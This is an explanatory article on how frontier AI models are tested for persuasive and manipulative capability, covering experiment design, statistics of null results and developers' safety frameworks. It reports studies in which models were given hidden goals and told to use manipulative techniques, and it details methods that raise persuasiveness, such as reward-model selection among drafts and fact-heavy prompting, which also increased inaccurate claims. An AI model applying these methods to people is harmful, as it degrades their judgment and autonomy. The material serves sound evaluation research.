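# Persuasion evaluations for frontier AI models: measuring the capability and interpreting null results across model generations

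## What persuasion evaluations are and why AI developers run them

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an AI model, usually a large language model, can change what people believe or do. In the most direct form, the model talks with volunteers and argues for a position. AI developers, government institutes and academics run these tests, and developers publish their results in the safety reports for new models, sometimes beside the previous model's results. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states in its results table that the model "shows no significant uplift versus prior models" in manipulating people.

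A null result is a comparison in which the testers found no statistically significant difference. It does not establish that nothing has changed between models. The two models may be equally persuasive, or the test may have been too small or too insensitive to detect a difference, and reports use the same wording in both cases.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why AI needs its own persuasion tests, even though politicians, advertisers and fraudsters persuaded people long before chatbots did. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply. Over a long exchange, it can shift someone's view in steps too small to notice. And chatbots have far too many conversations for people to review.

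### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Persuasion here means influence that changes a person's beliefs or behaviour. El-Sayed and colleagues divide it into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, illustrates the difference with a health chatbot that supplies facts to help someone make a well-informed decision and another that uses fear to push them into a bad one.

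El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

They also separate two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from how the person was influenced, whatever the result. Manipulation, for example, bypasses a person's judgement, which on many philosophical accounts is wrong in itself. A smoker who quits because a chatbot invented a frightening statistic has suffered a process harm, even though the outcome is good for him. Conversely, an AI system might use honest arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and the diet might then turn into an eating disorder, which is an outcome harm without a process harm.

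Persuasion evaluations measure two quantities, efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how much a model changes the beliefs or behaviour of the people it talks to. If support for a policy rises by 12 points among people who discussed it with the model, and by 7 among people who only read about it, the 5-point difference is a measure of efficacy. Propensity is how often a model attempts persuasion or uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. For example, a model that tells a hesitant user "everyone you know has already switched" is applying social pressure, which counts towards its propensity. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm.

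In nine experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative phrases did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. A program can count these phrases in a transcript without recruiting anyone, but a low count is poor evidence that a model cannot change minds.

The efficacy figures also need care. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because a participant's change of mind may come from honest arguments, manipulative ones or a mixture. Safety reports sometimes call the same kind of measure "manipulative efficacy". The outcomes are also mild, because researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on volunteers. They observe a shift of opinion, a signature on a petition or a small donation, and inferring serious harm from these is a matter of judgement.

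### How an experiment separates an effect from chance

People change their answers for many reasons, such as thinking a question over or forgetting where they first put the slider. A simple before-and-after comparison would count all these changes as effects of the model. A randomised experiment avoids this by assigning participants by chance either to talk to the model or to a baseline, which may be no message, a static text, a human persuader or an earlier model. The groups then differ systematically only in that respect. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or turned over cards with information on them, and then rated their belief again.

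Suppose 200 people take part, 100 in each group. Those who talk to the model move an average of 12 points towards the position it argues for, and those who read the cards move 7. The estimated effect is 5 points, but individuals vary a good deal around those averages, so another 200 volunteers would have produced a different figure.

The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. It is larger when individuals vary more and smaller when there are more people. If individual changes have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 20 points, the average for each group of 100 people has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

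The 95% confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with the data. It extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from −0.5 to 10.5 points. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the model and the cards were actually equally persuasive. In the example it is about 0.08, so the result is not statistically significant by the conventional threshold of p below 0.05. For a comparison like this one, p is below 0.05 when the 95% interval excludes zero. The next example has four times as many participants, with everything else the same.

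| People per group | Estimated effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 2.8 | −0.5 to 10.5 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 5 points | 1.4 | 2.2 to 7.8 | 0.0004 |

The model is equally persuasive in both rows. An author with only the first row would correctly report no significant difference, but the interval in that row is as compatible with an effect of 10 points as with no effect. A p-value of 0.08 means that a result at least this extreme would occur 8% of the time if the model had no effect, not that there is an 8% chance the model has no effect.

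A statistically significant difference can also be small. With 20,000 people in each group, a difference of half a point would be significant. The same arithmetic applies when the second group talks to an older model instead of reading cards. This is the comparison that "no significant uplift versus prior models" refers to.

When the outcome is a yes-or-no behaviour, testers often report an odds ratio. If 30 of 100 people sign a petition after talking to the model, the odds of signing are 30 to 70. If 15 of 100 sign after reading the cards, the odds are 15 to 85. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.4. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so an interval that includes 1 is compatible with "no effect".

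### Who tests, and under what rules

Developers run these tests because of their own rules and European ones, which have not all changed in the same direction.

In the first, beta version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological) and model autonomy. It graded each from low to critical. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, so a high grade for persuasion could in principle have stopped a release.

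In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. It announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead address the risk through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The reason had to do with the severity threshold in the revised framework, which OpenAI set deliberately high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Persuasion fits awkwardly under this definition because a distorted election or a slow loss of trust in public information may be very bad without producing a casualty count or a dollar figure.

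In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong called the removal the big unacceptable change, and more generally rejected guarding only against dangers that can be spelled out in detail. A narrower objection is that usage rules and misuse investigations may limit the damage a persuasive model does, but they do not measure how persuasive it is.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories with the most capable models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control. Developers can sign this voluntary 2025 code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act, for instance, bans subliminal techniques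 and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This makes efficacy the more relevant measurement for developers, but Akbulut and colleagues argue for counting manipulative techniques too, partly because testers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release.

The Code also makes it harder to tell which companies have dropped which risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework to meet the European rules and California's SB 53, as a member of the research organisation GovAI notes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), so a company's best-known safety policy is not a full list of the risks it has undertaken to assess. Akbulut and colleagues also name Anthropic among the developers whose public documents refer to harmful manipulation, or something close to it, but such a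 reference is much weaker than a commitment to run an experiment on people with each new model.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, does report a manipulation score, but no human participants are involved. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the test is a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games and the earlier Grok 4 won 13%. xAI concluded from the poor score on a simple test that the model's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk. This is a long step from a word game against a small model to the beliefs of human beings. The fall from 13% to 8% is hard to interpret too, because xAI gave neither the number of games nor a standard error. With 100 games for each model, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

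Google DeepMind has the most developed rules on the subject. Its Frontier Safety Framework is based on critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced such a level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. The current wording is in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published on 17 April and still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its conversations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale.

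Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially". It labels the level exploratory and describes research on severe manipulation risk as nascent. It does define "additional" harm as harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI, which is why its experiments include a group that reads cards instead of using a chatbot. Comparing a new model with an earlier one therefore does not directly show whether the new model has reached the level. A new model could perform exactly as well as its predecessor and still have reached the level, if the predecessor had already done so.

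Comparisons between generations help Google DeepMind judge how fast it is approaching a critical capability level. The company sets an alert threshold a little below each such level, to warn that models may reach it before the next round of assessment. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the two a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. Crossing the threshold leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, though the plan may consist of moving the threshold if the model still looks far from the critical level.

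The assumption holds only if persuasive ability does not rise by more than the buffer from one test to the next. Google DeepMind therefore allows for more frequent tests or different thresholds if progress is faster than expected. A run of flat results is a reason to keep the testing schedule and thresholds unchanged, but a poor one if the experiments could not have detected a rise.

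## Designing an experiment with human participants

Whether an argument persuades depends on who reads it, what they already think and where they come across it. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, therefore calls randomised trials "the gold standard" for measuring influence. In a standard trial, the testers recruit people, record their opinion on a topic, assign them at random to the model or the baseline, let the conversation run, record their opinion again and then offer them a chance to act on it. The testers may contact participants again months later, and they should tell everyone at the end what the study was really about. A poor choice at any of these steps can create a false difference between models or hide a real one.

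### Recruiting people and choosing topics

Many of the large studies recruit through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Recent UK studies paid about £12 an hour. Paid volunteers vary in how seriously they take the task, and some accounts are bots. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's study of petition signing, excluded anyone who failed a bot check or an attention check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) began with a short writing test, which suits a task that consists of typing. Testers should run such checks before they assign people to groups. A long chat may leave people more or less attentive than a page of text does, so later checks could remove different sorts of people from each group.

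People who sign up for paid studies are not a cross-section of the public, and results from one country may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in the UK, the US and India, and India differed significantly from the other two in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, these comparisons pooled the people who chatted with the model and the people who read cards. They show that Indian participants changed their minds or committed money at different rates, but not whether the model affected them differently.

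Paid participants also read a message because that is their job, whereas a campaign must first get voters to read it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and an ordinary survey experiment measures only acceptance. The gap between survey and real-world effects can be large. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation inside a survey had ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. This matters less when comparing two models, because both get the same captive audience, although such an audience may favour a model that writes at length.

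People who made up their minds about a topic long ago are hard to persuade, so a strong model and a weak one can get nearly the same score. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 points on one policy to 9.6 on another. The lead was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. Akbulut and colleagues used invented products in two of their three domains, so no participant had a prior opinion about the investment fund or the supplement. This makes changes of opinion easy to detect, but a preference between two fictional sleeping tablets is probably much easier to change than a vote. A sensible compromise is to use several topics, assign them at random and keep the same set for every model.

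### Recording the starting opinion and assigning people at random

A single 0–100 slider gives a noisy measure of opinion, so many studies average the answers to three related questions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the answers to the three questions were highly consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.90 before the conversation and 0.92 after it.

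Recording participants' starting opinions makes the estimate more precise, because final opinions differ mostly for reasons that predate the experiment. In the same study, final opinions had a standard deviation of 27 points. If starting and final opinions correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the starting opinion leaves an unexplained standard deviation of about 16 points (27 × √(1 − 0.8²)), and the standard error shrinks in proportion.

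The first answer also shows how far each person can move towards the position. Someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points, however good the argument. This may partly explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started relatively unfavourable to the position (at the 25th percentile) but 3.7 among those who started relatively favourable (at the 75th). Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, avoided the problem in their second experiment by having each chatbot argue against the participant's stated view and allowing no neutral answers.

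Asking the question first may shrink the effect that the test is meant to detect, because the question hints at what the study is about and some people may stick to their first answer to look consistent. It should not favour either group, since both answer the same question.

The software assigns each participant to a group at random, ideally on arrival, so that all the groups run at the same time. If testers ran the new model in November and compared it with the old model's results from March, they could not tell whether a difference came from the model or from changes in the volunteers or the news. They should also randomise the topic and the side the model argues, or one model may get positions that are easier to defend.

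### Holding the conversation

Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, while conversations in the petition study ran for two to ten. A high minimum exposes everyone to a meaningful amount of persuasion, but bored participants may quit the study. With a low minimum, the length of a conversation depends partly on how engaging the model is. An analyst who then looks only at the long conversations compares people who liked talking to one model with people who liked talking to the other, and loses the benefit of random assignment.

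Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly, but the evidence on this is fairly reassuring. According to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Mummolo and Peterson told people the hypothesis in a 2019 test with over 12,000 participants, and the treatment effects did not change. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, however, disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

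Researchers tend to withhold some information from participants. In the petition study, researchers instructed the models to hide their purpose. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the finance and health experiments that they were trying out a new platform, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. These choices are defensible if researchers properly debrief participants afterwards, but two models' results are comparable only if their participants knew the same things about the experiment.

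### Measuring again and accounting for drop-out

Once participants have answered the opinion questions again, analysts can keep the full change or reduce it to a yes or no. For people who started out against the model's position, Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether the opinion flipped, meaning that it crossed the midpoint of the scale. A shift from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but one from 10 to 45 does not. For everyone else, they recorded whether the opinion strengthened, meaning that it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Such cut-offs are easy to explain, but they discard information, so a test usually needs more people to detect the same improvement.

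Drop-out can do more damage, because it can undo the random assignment. Suppose 100 people talk to a model. It moves 90 of them 10 points towards its position and annoys the other 10 so much that they move 10 points away. The true average shift is 8 points towards the model's position. If the 10 annoyed people close the browser before the second questionnaire, the measured average is 10. A set of cards that annoyed nobody would not have its average inflated in this way.

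In the petition study, 4.0% of participants left after assignment in the first experiment and 2.9% in the second, with no evidence that the rates differed between models or persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants, but in two of their four experiments, people assigned to a human persuader left more often than those assigned to an AI. They checked their results with Lee bounds, which give a range for how large the effect could be once unequal drop-out is taken into account. If 96% of the AI group and 92% of the human group finish, the analyst removes about 4% of the AI group's finishers, starting with the most persuaded, and compares the averages again. This gives the low end of the range, and removing the least persuaded instead gives the high end. Even at the low end, the AI was more persuasive than the humans.

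### Offering a real action

Moving a slider to report an opinion takes almost no effort, so testers also measure whether persuasion changes what people do. In the petition study, participants could sign a real petition, on subjects such as facial recognition or the treatment of farm pigs, by entering a name and email address that the software passed to the petition website. In the first experiment, they could also donate part of a bonus of up to £4, or click a button repeatedly to raise 3p a time for the organisation behind the petition.

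Each outcome has a weakness. An opinion scale can detect small shifts in nearly every participant, but their answers have no consequences. A signature matters outside the study, but it can show an effect only in people who would not have signed anyway and could be persuaded to. A donation costs participants money, but giving up a £1 bonus they have only just received is a small sacrifice.

The choice of which petition to offer also affects what the signing rate measures. Akbulut and colleagues always showed participants a petition that matched their final opinion, and counted a signature as a success only if the petition also matched the model's goal. Participants whom the model failed to convince saw the opposite petition, so their signatures could not count. The signing rate in this study therefore rises partly because opinions changed, and is not an independent measure of willingness to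 act.

The petition study collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Compared with a neutral chat about a subject such as recycling, a persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the researchers found no evidence that effects on opinion and action went together. Supplying information drove changes of opinion but had no such advantage in getting people to sign. The second experiment compared eight strategies designed to produce action, including emotional appeals, plans for when and where to act, and requests for gradually larger commitments. The differences between the strategies were small.

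The likely reason is that opinions rose mainly among participants who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Suppose a study has 100 opponents and 100 supporters of a petition. One model argues from facts and raises the opponents' average opinion of the petition by 16 points, but they are still unwilling to sign. The supporters' opinions are already high and do not change. Overall, average opinion rises by 8 points and no more people sign. A second model changes no opinions but gets 30 more supporters to sign, so the signing rate rises by 15 percentage points. A test of opinion alone would rank the first model higher, even though the second is the greater concern for anyone worried about political mobilisation.

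"No evidence of a correlation" is itself a null result, and a correlation is hard to detect among strategies that barely differ in effect. Still, the data from Akbulut and colleagues show a similar split between opinion and behaviour. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to sign, seek advice or give up money, even though fewer of them strengthened their opinions. A null result on opinion is therefore weak evidence about behaviour, and an evaluation should measure both.

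Measuring several outcomes increases the risk that one of them will look significant by chance. Researchers usually guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing which outcome is the main one and how they will analyse it before they collect data. The petition study and the contest with expert persuaders were both preregistered.

### Following up and debriefing

A questionnaire given minutes after a chat cannot distinguish a lasting change of mind from passing agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, and most of the effect had gone by then. Drop-out is a bigger threat at follow-up than during the session. Of the 4,055 people in their three opinion experiments, 2,782 answered the follow-up, though the return rate did not differ between those who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human.

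Debriefing participants is an ethical requirement, especially when the researchers have deceived them. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the funds, supplements, non-profit organisations and market simulation were all fictional. The researchers debriefed every participant with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood.

The debrief also complicates the follow-up, since people who learn that a chatbot was trying to manipulate them may well change their minds back. Postponing the debrief until after the follow-up would leave them misled for months, which an ethics committee is unlikely to accept. The follow-up therefore often measures the combined effect of the conversation and the debrief.

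### Choosing a baseline

The same model can look formidable or feeble depending on what it is up against.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No message, or a chat on a neutral topic | Does the model persuade people at all? |
| Static cards or text | Does talking to the model persuade people more than reading does? |
| Campaign adverts | Is the model better than what campaigns already use? |
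| Paid laypeople | Is it better than an ordinary person with a reason to try? |
| Experts | Could it match or replace professionals? |
| An earlier model | Has persuasiveness changed since the last release? |

A neutral chat is usually a better control than no conversation, because it gives both groups the same experience apart from the persuasion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had its control group talk to a chatbot about travel. This mattered because half of its twelve topics were about AI chatbots, and merely using one might change what people think of them. The study also compared the opinion changes with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. The models, which were not instructed to persuade, tended to shift opinion in the same direction as the polls had.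 This comparison helps assess whether a model's influence resembles that of informed discussion, which the baselines in the table cannot do.

Human persuaders need an incentive to try, because a comparison with people who make little effort favours the model. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to steer quiz takers towards a right or wrong answer, and paid the quiz takers for answering correctly. Quiz takers chose the answer suggested by the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 67.5% of the time and the one suggested by human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the suggested answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Because some people would have picked the suggested answer anyway, the study also needed a group who took the quiz alone.

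Testers should run the baseline in the same experiment as the model. Chen and colleagues planned to show a campaign advert to part of their sample, but on one of their two issues a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used a figure from an earlier study, in which the advert had shifted 9.7% of people. Adjusting for differences between the two samples reduced that figure to 5.9%, even though both studies recruited through the same website and used nearly identical settings.

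An earlier model is the natural baseline for a new release, but comparing the two shows only how much persuasiveness has changed. Adding a neutral chat condition to the same experiment lets testers also measure how persuasive each model is.

### Manipulation in three domains

Akbulut and colleagues' experiments show how much can depend on the baseline. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 3,603 participants on public policy, 3,309 on finance and 3,189 on health. In the policy experiments, participants discussed a national issue and could then sign a petition and donate from a bonus of about $3. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake a real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer drawbacks, and could ask for advice or give up part of their bonus for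 a trial supply.

About a third of participants read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques ("explicit steering"). The rest talked to a model that had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive or invent facts ("non-explicit steering"). The table compares explicit steering with the cards. Each cell gives the percentage of people who showed the outcome with the cards, then with the model, followed by the odds ratio and its 95% confidence interval.

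| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion strengthened | 47% → 56%; 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 17% → 49%; 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 58% → 59%; 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Opinion flipped | 31% → 49%; 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 35% → 65%; 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 46% → 55%; 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Signed petition or sought advice | 34% → 40%; 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 17% → 20%; 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 20% → 21%; 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
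| Committed money | 12% → 15%; 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 52% → 62%; 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 10% → 11%; 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The model's odds ratios were highest in finance and lowest in health, even though it strengthened the opinions of 59% of people in health and only 49% in finance (first row). Its odds ratio was far higher in finance because the cards there persuaded hardly anyone, while the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, worked nearly as well as the model. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that stronger cards may explain part of the difference between domains. They also suggest that the model's safety training made it stilted on health, where participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The model did worse than the cards at strengthening health opinions under non-explicit steering, with an odds ratio of 0.73.

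Comparing the two kinds of steering also tests whether manipulation works. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes.

Explicit steering did strengthen more opinions in finance and health, and it also flipped more in health. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the cues were responsible.

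In the policy conversations, people who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while people who encountered attacks on an out-group, or doubts about the information around them, were more likely to. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two kinds of steering, because the researchers did not assign individual cues at random. For example, a model may appeal to fear when someone is resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

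King notes that behaviour in these laboratory conditions does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. Google DeepMind has released the materials, so other testers can run the same experiments with their own models and can also use better-matched cards.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who could persuade better than the AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, and the first three measured opinions on ten British policies. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters also chose the policies. The best performers in the three more skilled groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

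| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
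| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

Tournament selection, training and money all seem to have helped, but the debaters were still less persuasive than the AI. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. Their own improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant.

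The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the restricted version, the software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and the prompt asked for short messages. Models follow such requests loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of conversations already completed, the next day's target is (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*). For example, if *E* = 51, *M* = 60 and *p* = 0.4, the target is (51 − 24)/0.6 = 45 words.

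The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This null result is informative because the interval is narrow enough to make a difference as large as the unrestricted AI's 4.1-point lead unlikely. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims was closely correlated with the size of the effect, whether or not the claims were accurate.

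The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage comes largely from the volume of information it can deliver. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it cannot show which mattered more. The rules may also have held the humans back by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply. Anyone comparing models should be careful with limits on message length, because a cap that removes the AI's lead over champion debaters could also hide an improvement from one model to the next.

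In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, or to an AI about something unrelated. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3p per person (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised them by 6.6p (1.5 to 11.6).

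That makes the AI more than three times as effective as the canvassers, though the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is uncertain. The estimated difference of 14.7p is more precise, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, and the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers. The comparison used text conversations with a median length of ten minutes and a maximum gift of £1, so it does not show how the same canvassers would have done face to face.

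## Getting each model to persuade as well as it can

A chatbot's everyday answers are a poor guide to how persuasive it can be. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), models told to be persuasive relied even more on information than usual and largely stopped encouraging users to reflect. A capability test should measure what a determined person could get out of a model. This requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and training to bring out the model's full ability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind describes the target as the score a model would probably reach if testers put as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would.

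Weak elicitation can produce a false null result. Suppose an old model moves opinion by 10 points and a new one by 13 when each is given its best prompt. A tester who writes only "be persuasive" gets 8 points from both and reports no difference. Recruiting ten times as many people would only narrow the confidence interval around zero and make the false result look more certain. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

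### Which methods add the most

The best evidence on what makes a model persuasive comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025). Its three experiments included 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. In the persuasion groups, one of 19 models argued for one of 707 positions on British political issues. The researchers compared participants' final opinions, on a 0–100 scale, with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

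| Change | Gain in persuasive effect | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, similar size, different post-training | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Reward model added to developers' own chatbots | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
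| Personalisation | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from its initial body of text, increased persuasiveness the most, with relative gains of up to 51%, compared with up to 27% from prompting. Scale mattered less. The researchers' fitted curve predicts that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points, less than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart. The estimate for scale is much more certain for open models that the researchers had all tuned in the same way. Among chatbots that developers had tuned by their own methods, the gain per tenfold increase was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Testers should therefore treat a model with updated post-training as a new model, even if its size has not changed.

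The reward model is a second AI system that picks the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 replies, or 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored each draft, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The method doesn't alter the chatbot, so an outsider could use it with a commercial model.

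The gain was much smaller for developers' own chatbots. The researchers suggest that these chatbots' drafts are more consistent, so choosing the best of 20 gains little. Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers tested eight prompts. The prompt telling the model to supply facts and evidence did best. Moral reframing (linking the position to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing) did worse than the basic instruction. But the best prompt may depend on the outcome being measured. To raise money for Save the Children, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, because earlier work had found this effective at getting people to act.

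Personalisation had a small effect, adding no more than a point whichever method the researchers used. They tried giving models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, fine-tuning them on conversations that included personal details, and training reward models on the same kind of data.

More persuasive setups also tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

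To estimate the combined effect of the best methods, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict which conditions would be most persuasive. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, drawn from data the statistical model had not seen, the average effect was 15.9 points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16% across all conversations. A tester who used a typical condition from this study would therefore have missed about 40% of the effect that the same tools could produce.

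### Message length, tools and thinking time

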